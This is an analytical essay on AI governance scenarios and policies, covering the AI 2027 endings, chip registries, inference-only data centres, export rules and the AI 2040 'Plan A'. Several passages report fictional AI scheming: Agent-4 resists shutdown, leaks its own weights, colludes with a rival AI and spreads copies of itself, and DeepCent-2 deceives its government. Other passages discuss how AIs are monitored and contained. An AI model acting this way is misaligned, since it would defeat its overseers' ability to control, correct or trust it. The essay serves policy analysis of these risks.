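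The Chinese government discovers the truth in about 2030, when its own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress large pro-democracy protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. Countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. The AI Futures Project thinks that most people in this future end up much better off than they expected in 2025. But the secret treaty gives people in China no protection, so how they fare depends on the goodwill of Safer-4 and the Americans who control it.

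A later variation shows how much the terms might depend on bargaining strength. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are close rivals, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, joins forces with DeepCent's AI, and later spreads copies of itself around the world. This story also has a Consensus-1, which, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, would limit Agent-4 to 25 per cent of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50 per cent. If both AIs used their full allowance, people would have only a quarter left, whereas Safer-4 wins most of space in the slowdown ending.

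### Checking what superhuman AIs have designed

An inspector can confirm that a data centre has removed its old chips and that nobody has altered the new ones. But a tamper-evident seal can't reveal a flaw that the designers deliberately built into the chips, and the inspector can't tell whether Consensus-1 has the aims that its designers claim. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written set of rules can also align it to a treaty. Even if that is true, the treaty's signatories must still trust the AIs that do the aligning.

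The best reason to trust the design is that the two AIs that made it distrust each other. Each would search the chips and Consensus-1 for anything that secretly favoured the other, and each is clever enough to find it. This should make the design fair to both AIs, but it doesn't protect people from a feature that both AIs want, and in the race ending they both want all of Consensus-1. The White House is safer in the slowdown ending only because Safer-4 tells it the truth, and the evidence that Safer-4 is honest also comes largely from AIs.

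Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose an arrangement that relies much less on advanced technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they argue that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That might work while people can still understand the research they are auditing, but by July 2028 OpenBrain's own staff can no longer follow the company's research.

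Even an honest Consensus-1 would leave people little room to change their minds about the treaty. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raises this objection to the 2026 story, calls Consensus-1 "the heat-death of Human Agency", and doubts that people would remain in charge under it. The phrase is melodramatic, but the worry is reasonable because Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order, so a mistake in the treaty could be permanent.

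The designers can't easily let people cancel the treaty, because that would make it much less valuable to DeepCent-2. They could allow amendments when both governments agree, which would help correct honest mistakes. But DeepCent-2 would presumably refuse any clause that let people take back its share of space.

### Why China would trust its negotiator

In AI 2027, Beijing accepts a treaty from DeepCent-2, an AI that American diplomats had accused of disloyalty a month earlier. This is fairly believable because DeepCent-2 is extremely persuasive, advises the government, and has had time to produce a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. China also has few alternatives, since replacing its AI would mean falling further behind.

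Still, the deception could easily fail. Chinese officials might wonder why the Americans had stopped warning them about DeepCent-2 just as it brought them a peace treaty. One of the several people in the White House who know the secret might also leak it. A leak would be especially dangerous before the United States passed the 40 per cent threshold, because China would learn of the trick while the Americans could still win a fight.

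The deal is also risky for the Americans, because DeepCent-2 has admitted to being a liar and Safer-4 can't be sure that DeepCent-2 has revealed all its goals. Consensus-1 reduces this risk, since it is supposed to enforce the terms whatever either AI intends. But the deal still gives a misaligned superintelligence a permanent share of space, and Consensus-1 would have to contain that AI for as long as it existed.

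### Making a deal after the race is nearly over

China has much more to bargain with in December 2027 than in July 2028. In December its AI is as good as OpenBrain's, and a slowdown could preserve that balance. By July it has a weaker AI, far fewer chips and a negotiator working against it, so the treaty mostly makes America's advantage permanent.

The United States has little reason to agree earlier if it expects to keep gaining. The president turns down a compromise in February 2028, and he makes a similar choice in the race ending, where the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

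The late treaty still has some value, because it averts a war that China had been threatening and slows the arms build-up. A war fought with superhuman weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, so even a very unequal peace might be better. But the treaty does not make the arrival of superintelligence safer, because OpenBrain has already built Safer-4 in a hurry. If OpenBrain's alignment researchers had missed a serious flaw in Safer-4, the treaty would have entrenched that flaw.

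The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write than the race ending because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. It calls the ending its best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, intense work on alignment, and "virtuous people winning power struggles", which concedes much of MIRI's complaint about miracles.

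The AI Futures Project also says it wrote the ending partly to draw criticism from people who are more optimistic. It thinks many of them, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something similar. It asks them to write their own ten-page scenario showing how they expect to succeed. It has the impression from private conversations that most people at the leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all.

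## The early policy recommendations: a chip registry and inference-only data centres

In *AI 2027*, the talks of December 2027 fail partly because neither government is convinced that it could catch the other cheating. To address this problem years before a treaty is needed, Marsh suggests in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the US government build a registry of AI chips and prepare a way to convert data centres so that they can run AI models but can't train new ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

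The AI Futures Project published the post on its blog on 9 December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027* and seven months before *Plan A*. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research centre Constellation, wrote it as a guest after working closely with the team. It isn't official policy, but Marsh says most of the project's employees tentatively agree with it, and Kokotajlo and Larsen gave feedback on drafts.

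### Plans A to D

The team had been using four letters internally to sort strategies for developing advanced AI, and Marsh explains what they mean:

- Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the US and China, to slow AI development down. Each country needs ways to check that the other isn't training forbidden models.
- Plan B has no strong agreement, but the US government is fully committed. It builds a lead of at least a year over China, works with cooperative AI projects and sabotages the others. It then spends the lead on having AI systems do alignment research.
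- Plan C is a race between companies with little government involvement. The leaders worry about alignment and gather as much compute and power as they can, so that they have time to spend on safety later.
- Plan D is also a race between companies, but the leading company isn't worried. Only a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh also calls Plan A a "ten year takeoff", and the 2026 scenario kept both the name and the ten-year length. He much prefers Plan A to Plan B, and Plan B to the other two. He writes that a takeover by AI or by people is "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, by which he presumably means at most half as likely. He doesn't show how he arrived at this estimate. He considers Plan A the least likely of the four to happen and Plans C and D the most likely.

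The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is best described as a government attempting Plan B after letting the companies race for too long. The president arranges the transfer of compute to OpenBrain, officials sit on the committee that controls the AI, and American cyberattacks slow DeepCent down, all of which are features of Plan B. But the ending lacks Plan B's year-long lead, since OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead and loses it. Marsh also calls Plan C "slowdown", which suggests a link with this ending, and OpenBrain does gather compute in order to spend time on alignment, as in Plan C.

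It also ends in one of the ways Marsh foresees for Plan B. He lists four ways out of a race with China: the US could impose its will with AI it controls, hand power to AIs that may be misaligned, provoke China into escalating towards war, or make a deal late. He expects a late deal to be harder to verify because both countries will have spent years producing chips as adversaries.

### Preparing for a deal before anyone wants one

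Marsh thinks the government must first understand the problem. He proposes a small joint committee of Congress that would investigate AI companies for two years, with the power to summon their leaders and see confidential information. He also wants more technical experts in the White House and the Commerce Department.

The government should meanwhile prepare for a narrow first agreement with China. Each country would be open about its AI progress and let the other verify what happened in its large data centres, but neither would have to limit its research. A stricter agreement could later use the same inspections.

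Marsh thinks such an agreement could be ruined if one country suspected the other of having secret chips or of using its declared chips to train forbidden models. The registry addresses secret chips, and converting data centres to inference only addresses forbidden training.

A month earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) had proposed a coalition led by the US and China that would also track chips and verify their use. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, whereas a converted data centre could do no training at all. Unlike Marsh's two measures, it would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, even when that research needs no large training run.

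### What a chip registry would record

The registry would be a database of every AI chip above some level of performance, measured in arithmetic operations per second, with its location and owner. Marsh also wants it to cover production, so that investigators could compare the number of chips made with the number registered or scrapped. If factories had made 10 million chips, owners had registered 9.6 million and inspectors had confirmed that 200,000 were scrap, another 200,000 would be missing. But a 2 per cent error in the production figure would be as large as that gap. The same percentage error can conceal more chips as the world's stock grows, which is a good reason to start counting early.

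The US could start locating chips abroad without anyone's permission. Marsh would have the intelligence agencies look for big data centres, which are easy to see and give off a lot of heat. He thinks the agencies could find a high proportion of the world's compute.

They would have more trouble working out what was inside. At the 800 watts per H100e of OpenBrain's network in late 2025, a 100-megawatt site would contain about 125,000 H100e. If its chips were twice as efficient, it would contain 250,000. An outside observer who knows a site's power use may therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of two.

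For chips in the United States, the government could ask owners for the information it needs. Marsh suggests using the information-gathering power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps it in force. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, notes that the government used this power in January 2024 to collect information about advanced AI development. That September, the government proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but never finalised it. A registry needs regular reporting because a single survey goes out of date as owners buy, sell and move chips.

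The US could later merge its registry with a Chinese one, or compare the two. With a comparison, neither country would have to trust the other's figures. If China declared 100,000 chips at a site that seemed to use enough power for 250,000, American officials would know where to ask for an inspection.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wondered whether the registry needed a government, since nonprofit analysts can find data centres easily enough. Epoch AI already publishes useful estimates of who uses how many chips, but analysts can't force a company to say which chips it owns. Another reader pointed out that China apparently believes the weaker side in a nuclear standoff should be less open than the stronger one. If China thinks the same about AI, it may refuse to share a registry while it is behind.

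### How data centres would become inference-only

Marsh assumes that a deal might come suddenly. If unplugging a data centre were the only way to stop it from training models, the deal would also stop everyone from using existing models. AI companies, which Marsh expects to be extremely powerful by then, would lose their main source of revenue and lobby hard against the agreement.

He therefore wants an "inference-only retrofitting package", equipment that lets a data centre run models from an approved list and prevents it from training others. The government would first pay to develop the equipment, perhaps through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the American chip industry. It would then test it in small American data centres.

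Once the package worked, regulators would either require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion or relax other rules for companies that made theirs ready. An agency would train and vet a few thousand installers and auditors. It would also keep a plan for converting a large share of the country's compute as soon as a deal required it.

Going by *AI 2027* and Dean's forecast, American owners would have about 70 million H100e at the end of 2027. If 3,000 people had to convert all of them in three months, each would have to convert about 23,000 H100e, or roughly 360 every working day. This may be possible, because one device might cover a whole rack of chips and many newer chips are each worth several H100e. It would be much easier if most data centres already had the necessary fittings, so Marsh's rule for new buildings may matter more than the number of installers.

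Keeping inference running should reduce the companies' resistance, but probably not by as much as Marsh hopes. According to IFP, the leading AI companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers. They could use the freed chips to serve customers if there were enough demand. But investors are also paying for future models, which an inference-only rule would prevent the companies from building.

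Marsh doesn't say who would approve the models on the list. This omission is important because an approved model could still do AI research. Agent-4's copies in *AI 2027* are doing inference when they design better algorithms. They would need training compute to build a successor, but they could design one in advance and train it when the agreement ended or in a secret data centre. The list would have to exclude models that were too good at research, or auditors would have to monitor what approved models did.

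### A more cautious view of consolidation

Marsh also discusses laws that would explicitly allow the federal government to consolidate compute and so widen America's lead over China. He classes them as "scarier" policies, along with a greater ability to sabotage foreign data centres. Both would improve the US position if negotiations failed.

The case for this is that a country with a bigger lead can use more of it to work on safety, and that China would have more reason to negotiate if it expected to lose a race. But the US would have less reason to negotiate, and China might treat the preparations as a threat. Marsh is generally worried about such measures because they are inherently risky and escalatory.

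In *AI 2027*, consolidation makes Chinese leaders more anxious for a slowdown but gives the American president less reason to accept one.

The kind of law Marsh describes would give the scenario's merger a firmer legal basis. But Congress would have to pass it in public, so Beijing might learn of the plan years before any president used the law. Marsh is also unsure about a government-run "Manhattan Project for AI". It could reduce racing among American companies, but it could also concentrate power, and he doubts that a purely American project would solve alignment.

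By the time of *Plan A*, the group wanted compute to be spread out. Scott Alexander explains the change in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He describes the merger in *AI 2027* as a gradual semi-nationalisation in which company leaders and the most ambitious parts of the government share the gains, leaving ordinary people little say. If governments followed *Plan A*, the group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. After the consolidation in *AI 2027*, no rival to OpenBrain meets that standard, and even DeepCent has only a fifth as much compute.

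The AI Futures Project first presented chip consolidation as the move that saves the world in AI 2027's slowdown ending, and later as an example of what the next plan should avoid. This isn't a complete reversal, because the project never recommended the slowdown ending.

### What the January 2026 export rule covers

Five weeks after Marsh's post, the US government began to collect some of the information a registry would need, although it was trying to sell chips to China at the time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, had by default refused licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, it now decides case by case.

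To qualify, an exporter must report how many chips of that model it has shipped to American customers, and its sales to China and Macau can't exceed half that number. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. The application must also list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or owned by companies based there. An independent American laboratory checks that the chips perform as described, though it may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip.

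Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The conditions are mainly meant to protect American supplies and keep the chips from unauthorised users.

Alexander overstates how close these rules come to *Plan A*'s when he argues on Astral Codex Ten that they already go a substantial fraction of the way. They give the government a partial list of buyers and users for one class of chips in two places. They don't count the chips in American data centres by site or cover Chinese-made chips. They also exclude the newest chips, because the Bureau still presumes that it will refuse to license them. The rule limits who may use the exported chips but lets approved users train models on them, so it supplies no part of the retrofit.

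It does record large users, which Marsh's registry would not. He would list a chip's owner and location, but companies often rent chips in other countries. According to IFP, the White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. A registry of owners and locations could list all of those chips correctly without revealing that a Chinese developer was using them, so it would need to list large users too.

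### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to prove that their AI chips are still in authorised places, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill. The aim is to stop smugglers from secretly diverting the chips. The bill leaves the choice of technology open and allows periodic on-site audits for data centres without an internet connection.

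One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message over the internet and time its reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a trusted server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from that server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. The reply must carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or a different machine could answer for it. The Center for AI Safety says that working prototypes exist and that Nvidia agrees it could do this with software.

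This would keep registry entries for exported chips up to date, which matters because smuggling is a large source of error. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If each were as powerful as an H100 and ran as efficiently as OpenBrain's network, they could repeat GPT-4's training in under six days, but would need more than seven years to train the model that OpenBrain is planning in late 2025. A registry that missed these chips would still be good enough to detect the largest projects of that time, but would become less adequate as algorithms improved.

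The bill would provide no information about what a chip was computing. It had not become law by August 2026, when IFP urged Congress to pass it.

### Building and testing the missing technology

IFP's August 2026 report comes closest to Marsh's proposals, but IFP isn't sure that AI development should slow down. It wants the government to be able to slow it down if AI systems take over AI research and this proves dangerous. It also wants stricter export controls to lengthen the American lead, a policy on which Marsh and the AI Futures Project's staff were divided or unsure.

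For the registry, IFP would have the Bureau of Industry and Security collect customer records from American chipmakers. Intelligence agencies would use satellite and infrared images, spies, intercepted communications and information about chip supplies to look for large concentrations of compute abroad. The proposal is very close to Marsh's design. The sales records would cover nearly all chips only if tighter controls on chipmaking equipment kept China from producing many of its own, which IFP hopes they would do.

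An inference-only data centre would need verification technology, but IFP reports that no method is mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. It proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI. The consortium would buy or borrow hardware for experiments. One set of connected servers can cost over $3 million, and a good prototype cluster might cost tens of millions. DARPA would fund complete prototypes, as it funded satellites and sensors in the 1960s to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

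The most useful proposal is a contest between teams that each control a small cluster of real AI chips. The teams would make mock agreements, such as one that allows inference but forbids the main stage of training, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. This is a much better test than Marsh's trial installations alone, because a data centre owner who wants the equipment to work won't try very hard to defeat it. IFP concedes that no contest would match the efforts of a national intelligence service.

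The consortium would then coordinate construction of a pilot data centre that could run advanced models, verify its own use and keep costs acceptable. Intelligence agencies would try to fool its verification system. If they failed, the government would have a working design for the package that Marsh wants to install across the country.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is a shorter version of the report. It rules out any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A law consolidating chips would be hard to reconcile with that condition, but their verification proposals fit it easily because they would leave the chips with their owners.

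| Measure | Contribution to the registry | Contribution to the retrofit | Main gaps | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 export rule | Buyers and some remote users of certain chips sold to China and Macau | None | American data centres, the newest chips and Chinese-made chips | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Regular proof of where exported chips are | None | What the chips are running | Not yet law in August 2026 |
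| IFP's proposals | Chipmakers' sales records and intelligence on foreign compute | Test hardware, a cheating contest and a pilot data centre | Trained installers and a duty to make new data centres convertible | Recommendations published in August 2026 |

All these measures are American, but a treaty would need China to accept the equipment and open its own data centres. IFP suggests using the two governments' September 2026 dialogue on AI risk to start discussing which verification technologies to use and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party. Marsh's narrow first deal would go further, since each country would begin checking the other's large data centres.

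## AI 2040: Plan A's joint control of chips

Marsh's registry and retrofit would prepare the United States for a deal with China that might never happen. In *AI 2040*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, after a US presidential election in which AI is the main issue. China agrees partly because it expects to lose the race otherwise. Since neither country trusts the other, the AI Futures Project tried to design rules that would protect each country even if the other cheated whenever it could.

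### From a stopgap to a full regime

The US and China begin with a crude agreement. They declare where their chips are, and for about six months in 2029 the whole world stops training new models, while data centres go on running the old ones. Inspectors can check a complete stop fairly easily with declarations and visits. Once companies are allowed to train some models but not others, inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the equipment for this would take one to two years to prepare.

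In the scenario, the necessary infrastructure is in place by 2030. Engineers must have started before the deal or worked very fast, so the timetable depends on the kind of early research that Marsh and IFP recommend.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, declare their chips and stop new training for about six months |
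| 2030 | The infrastructure for the full regime is in place |
| After 2030 | Companies may no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under a limit that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | The limit stops rising, near the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | People give aligned AIs control of the most dangerous weapons, and superintelligence follows |

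### From the chip factory to the whitesite

The full regime begins with the supply of new chips. Factories that make AI chips must register with the government and admit inspectors from both countries. The factories may sell only to licensed customers, who must also register. Customers need further permission to resell chips.

Alexander considers controlling new chips the easy part, because so few companies design or make AI chips. It also soon becomes the most important part. If the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, as Dean expected through 2027, new chips will provide 56 per cent of all compute after one year and 80 per cent after two. If the stock grows by only 25 per cent a year, those figures fall to 20 and 36 per cent, and the two governments will depend for much longer on finding old chips.

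To find the old chips, the United States and China look for large data centres and trace smaller groups of chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would locate 98.5 per cent of them.

The chips then go to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country may inspect. A large data centre could presumably be licensed in place, but owners of small clusters would have to move their chips. Moving them may be a bigger job than Alexander's summary suggests. The consolidation in *AI 2027* leaves out scattered American chips, which the president can ignore when he only wants a bigger lead. Under Plan A, he has to account for them, or China will suspect that he is hiding them.

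To get a licence, a whitesite must be very secure against cyberattack. Some whitesites only run approved models, much as Marsh's converted data centres would. Others may also train models. Their operators must publish basic information, such as the size of each training run, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. American and Chinese auditors make sure the monitoring equipment is installed and that nobody has tampered with it.

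The sites also have to keep AIs and thieves from getting the weights out. Guards search people for USB drives, and Plan A limits the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, the three terabytes that Chinese spies copy in under two hours in *AI 2027* would take five weeks. Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades. For a model of that size, that is true only if thieves can use no more than about half a per cent of the connection unnoticed. Future models may be much larger, but the limit alone protects less than he suggests.

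### How either country could stop the other's chips

Inspection would let the United States detect Chinese cheating but not stop it. Plan A therefore gives each country a way to shut down the other's compute. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that cryptographic software in the chips would eventually let either government halt them at any time. If the software isn't ready in time, he expects cruder kill switches.

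A government preparing to break the deal might try to disable the switches first. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes putting new data centres where their owners can't defend them. China builds its new ones in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The host countries receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces will move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China will destroy its chips so that the United States can't take them. The United States will do the same in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to *Executive summary* (2026), an unofficial guide to the plan.

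The aim is to prevent either country from leaving the agreement with the huge stock of chips it has built up under it. Without a threat to destroy those chips, Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. *Executive summary* cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls this the "dry tinder" problem because years of construction would leave enough chips for an extremely fast intelligence explosion if the rules failed. In a supplement to the plan, Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if scaling up quickly has large benefits and both verification and the threat to destroy the chips are reliable.

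The third condition is doubtful on political grounds alone. Canadian voters would have to accept thousands of Chinese data centres on the explicit understanding that America could easily invade their country. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), can't see them agreeing, however large the economic benefits. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks they would if the benefits were large enough.

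Destroying all the chips might also hurt one country much more than the other. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and America gets 60 per cent of its output from AI while China gets 40 per cent. Without the chips, China's economy would be one and a half times as large as America's. A critic raises this danger in a discussion of the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), and adds that an unstable leader might destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI. He also compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably argue over evidence of a dangerous AI project.

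The size of the punishment is also a problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. By then, stopping all the AIs would stop most of the economy, so a threat to do so over a modest violation would be hard to believe. The software would be more useful if governments could stop a single suspicious data centre and restart it after an inspection, which would give them a response stronger than a complaint but less damaging than shutting down each other's economies.

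Some people who worry about concentrated power prefer this kind of switch to the alternatives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, likes that anyone who used it would "trigger a global compute winter" that also affected them. He considers this a big improvement on a system that lets a few governments cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. The advantage depends on the shutdown also affecting whoever triggers it. Software that can stop a single suspicious site could also be used against an unpopular company, so rules for selective use would need at least as much care as the switch itself.

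### What the chip controls must enforce

Plan A allows AI progress to continue after 2029. Starting in the early 2030s, companies train steadily better models, but no model may exceed a ceiling on AI capability. The US and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate.

The AI Futures Project wants most of this improvement to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Governments can control the size of a run because they control the chips, but they can't take back an algorithm that people have learned, and a better algorithm would help anyone with hidden chips. The ceiling therefore needs limits on the amount of computing in a training run and on the methods a company uses. The countries also agree that the models they release to the public should be bad at AI research, because users could otherwise get around the ceiling with them.

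By the mid-2030s, the best AIs are about as capable as top human experts, and the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability. Data centres then run millions or billions of copies, many of them working on alignment. Developers keep these AIs inside secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander thinks such precautions could contain an AI at this level but not a superintelligence.

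Stopping at this point is hard because, in the AI Futures Project's default forecast, AIs go from outperforming top human experts to being superintelligent in only two months. Under Plan A, the chip controls have to prevent that step for about five years, while the world has far more compute than when the deal began. A small breach that would have mattered little in 2030 might be disastrous in 2036.

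In the scenario, researchers are very confident by 2040 that they have aligned their AIs. They give the AIs control over things such as nuclear weapons, so that no human can use them to start a war or seize power, while governments continue to make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says it happens so soon to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs say they need that long.

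### Who decides where the ceiling is

In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while it works. This could be extremely profitable, but it could also make existing safety tests useless, because they examine a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators want to allow the research, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

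The critic sees this as a serious gap in the plan and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Treaties usually give countries a procedure for settling disputes so they don't have to rely on threats every time. Under Plan A, nations ban practices that a majority considers unsafe, but the majority is "weighted by bargaining clout", and nothing guarantees that the powerful countries will choose wisely.

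Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments handle disputes case by case. He would welcome a better procedure, but thinks open research and a mutual threat to destroy compute are already a significant improvement on an uncontrolled race.

He may be right, but the ceiling will require many such decisions, and delay could favour whichever country wants to go ahead. The treaty could at least keep a disputed method banned until both governments approve it. The Chinese company would then have to wait while the leaders argued. Either country could abuse this veto to hold back the other, so they would still need to bargain, but a deadlock would leave the ceiling unchanged.

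### Sharing research and compute

Unlike the consolidation in *AI 2027*, Plan A leaves existing developers in business. Alexander expects companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to train and sell models from whitesites, most of which would still belong to technology companies.

To keep one of them from pulling ahead, the plan requires "total research transparency". Companies have to publish their algorithms, code and experiments, but they keep their model weights and some training data secret. Anyone may buy computing time at a research site and run experiments on the latest models. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) summarizes the rule's purpose well: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

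The rule would also weaken the incentive to race. At present, a company that finds a better training method can use it for months before its competitors work it out. If the company had to publish the method immediately, it would gain much less from taking risks to find it. Outside researchers could also check a company's safety claims. In AI 2027, nobody outside OpenBrain can do this by the time it builds Safer-4.

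The AI Futures Project accepts that publishing the research would give better algorithms to anyone running a secret project, and that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. It still prefers full publication to letting only auditors from the two governments see the research, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

Published algorithms are of little use without chips, so other countries receive compute. They agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI creates. Alexander describes them as observers who "sort of" vote, which suggests the United States and China would still make the main decisions.

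If there are about ten companies in three to six countries in 2035, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the leader will have at most 31 per cent of their combined compute, because each of the others must have at least a quarter as much as the leader. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain has half of the world's compute after consolidation. The capability ceiling also makes a lead in compute less dangerous, because the largest company could run up to four times as many AIs as a smaller company but couldn't legally train more capable ones.

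Power could still be very unequal between countries. The forecast would be correct even if eight of the ten companies were American and two other countries had one each. Alexander elsewhere imagines ten to fifteen companies with roughly equal AIs, but most countries would still have no leading developer of their own. They would have to trust the United States and China to keep providing the chips and access they had promised.

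Plan A would still preserve independent checks on AI developers much better than consolidation would, because rivals would keep comparable models and a commercial reason to report each other's mistakes.

### Whether the regime would be a surveillance state

Many critics of Plan A objected more to the inspections than to the ceiling. According to Alexander, some called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and restrict government searches. Naam accepts that the AI Futures Project means to prevent authoritarian rule, but he considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

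Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the American government already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies have to register. Factories also have to admit inspectors, and pharmacies have to show that they are secure and record each sale in a database that doctors throughout the state can read. Patients and doctors find this very annoying, and it sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the system hasn't turned the United States into a police state.

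He guesses that Plan A would make the AI chip industry one of the 5 per cent of American industries with the most annoying regulations, up from about average now. Plan A might also raise chip prices by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent increase would cancel roughly one month of that decline.

Chip factories are few and large, so the government could inspect them without searching anyone's home. This is a good answer to people who think that registering factories and inspecting data centres must lead to dictatorship. But unlike a bottle of pills, the chips in a data centre process people's letters and business plans, and under Plan A a foreign government would help monitor those chips.

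*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concentrates on the danger of government surveillance. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, a government with access to every AI data centre could learn nearly everything about them. It argues that readers should find Plan A as alarming as a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

Alexander points out that privacy is already poor. In February 2026, someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months earlier killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen OpenAI employees had reportedly discussed whether to warn the authorities about the account's descriptions of gun violence, but the company decided not to. Alexander argues that Plan A would improve privacy because it calls for consumer AI services with "zero data retention", meaning the company doesn't store what users write.

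The promise is much narrower than that sounds. According to the critic, the plan sets three worldwide limits on compute for running AI models:

- Up to 100,000 H100e may run with guaranteed zero data retention.
- Up to 100 million H100e may run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.
- Up to 100 billion H100e may run with no such guarantee.

If the world used all of this compute, about one part in a million would have the full guarantee, and 99.9 per cent would have none. The fully private allowance for the whole world is 4 per cent of OpenBrain's compute in late 2025. The critic also finds no mechanism that would make a government honour the promise, and he describes the provision for private use as a hope rather than a plan.

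Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would probably be even worse in an uncontrolled race, with fewer leading companies and less public knowledge of how they train their AIs. He also concedes that Plan A would still work fairly well with a much larger private allowance, so the strictest privacy limits are not essential to the deal. The AI Futures Project could adopt the larger allowance, which would remove one of the best arguments against its plan.

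One commenter suggests that competition might also protect privacy, because companies under a common ceiling would look for other ways to attract customers, and European governments would demand reliable audits before trusting an AI with state secrets. The critic doubts that governments would extend that protection to foreigners. He would rather rely on small companies that specialise in privacy, but these usually need open-weight models.

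Mowshowitz thinks the disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do. If superintelligence isn't coming, he says, people should oppose Plan A, because it would have real drawbacks without its main benefit. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of both a very fast rise in AI capability and a real risk of losing control. Neither position determines how much private computing the plan should allow, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 can still want a treaty under which fewer people's messages are read.

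### The ban on open-weight models

Alexander concedes that ending new open-weight models would be a loss of freedom. After 2030, the two governments would stop companies from training new models for release, but nobody would search computers for existing ones.

The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons for concern about powerful open-weight models. A secret project could use one to start its own intelligence explosion. Terrorists might use one to design a biological weapon, because users can easily remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

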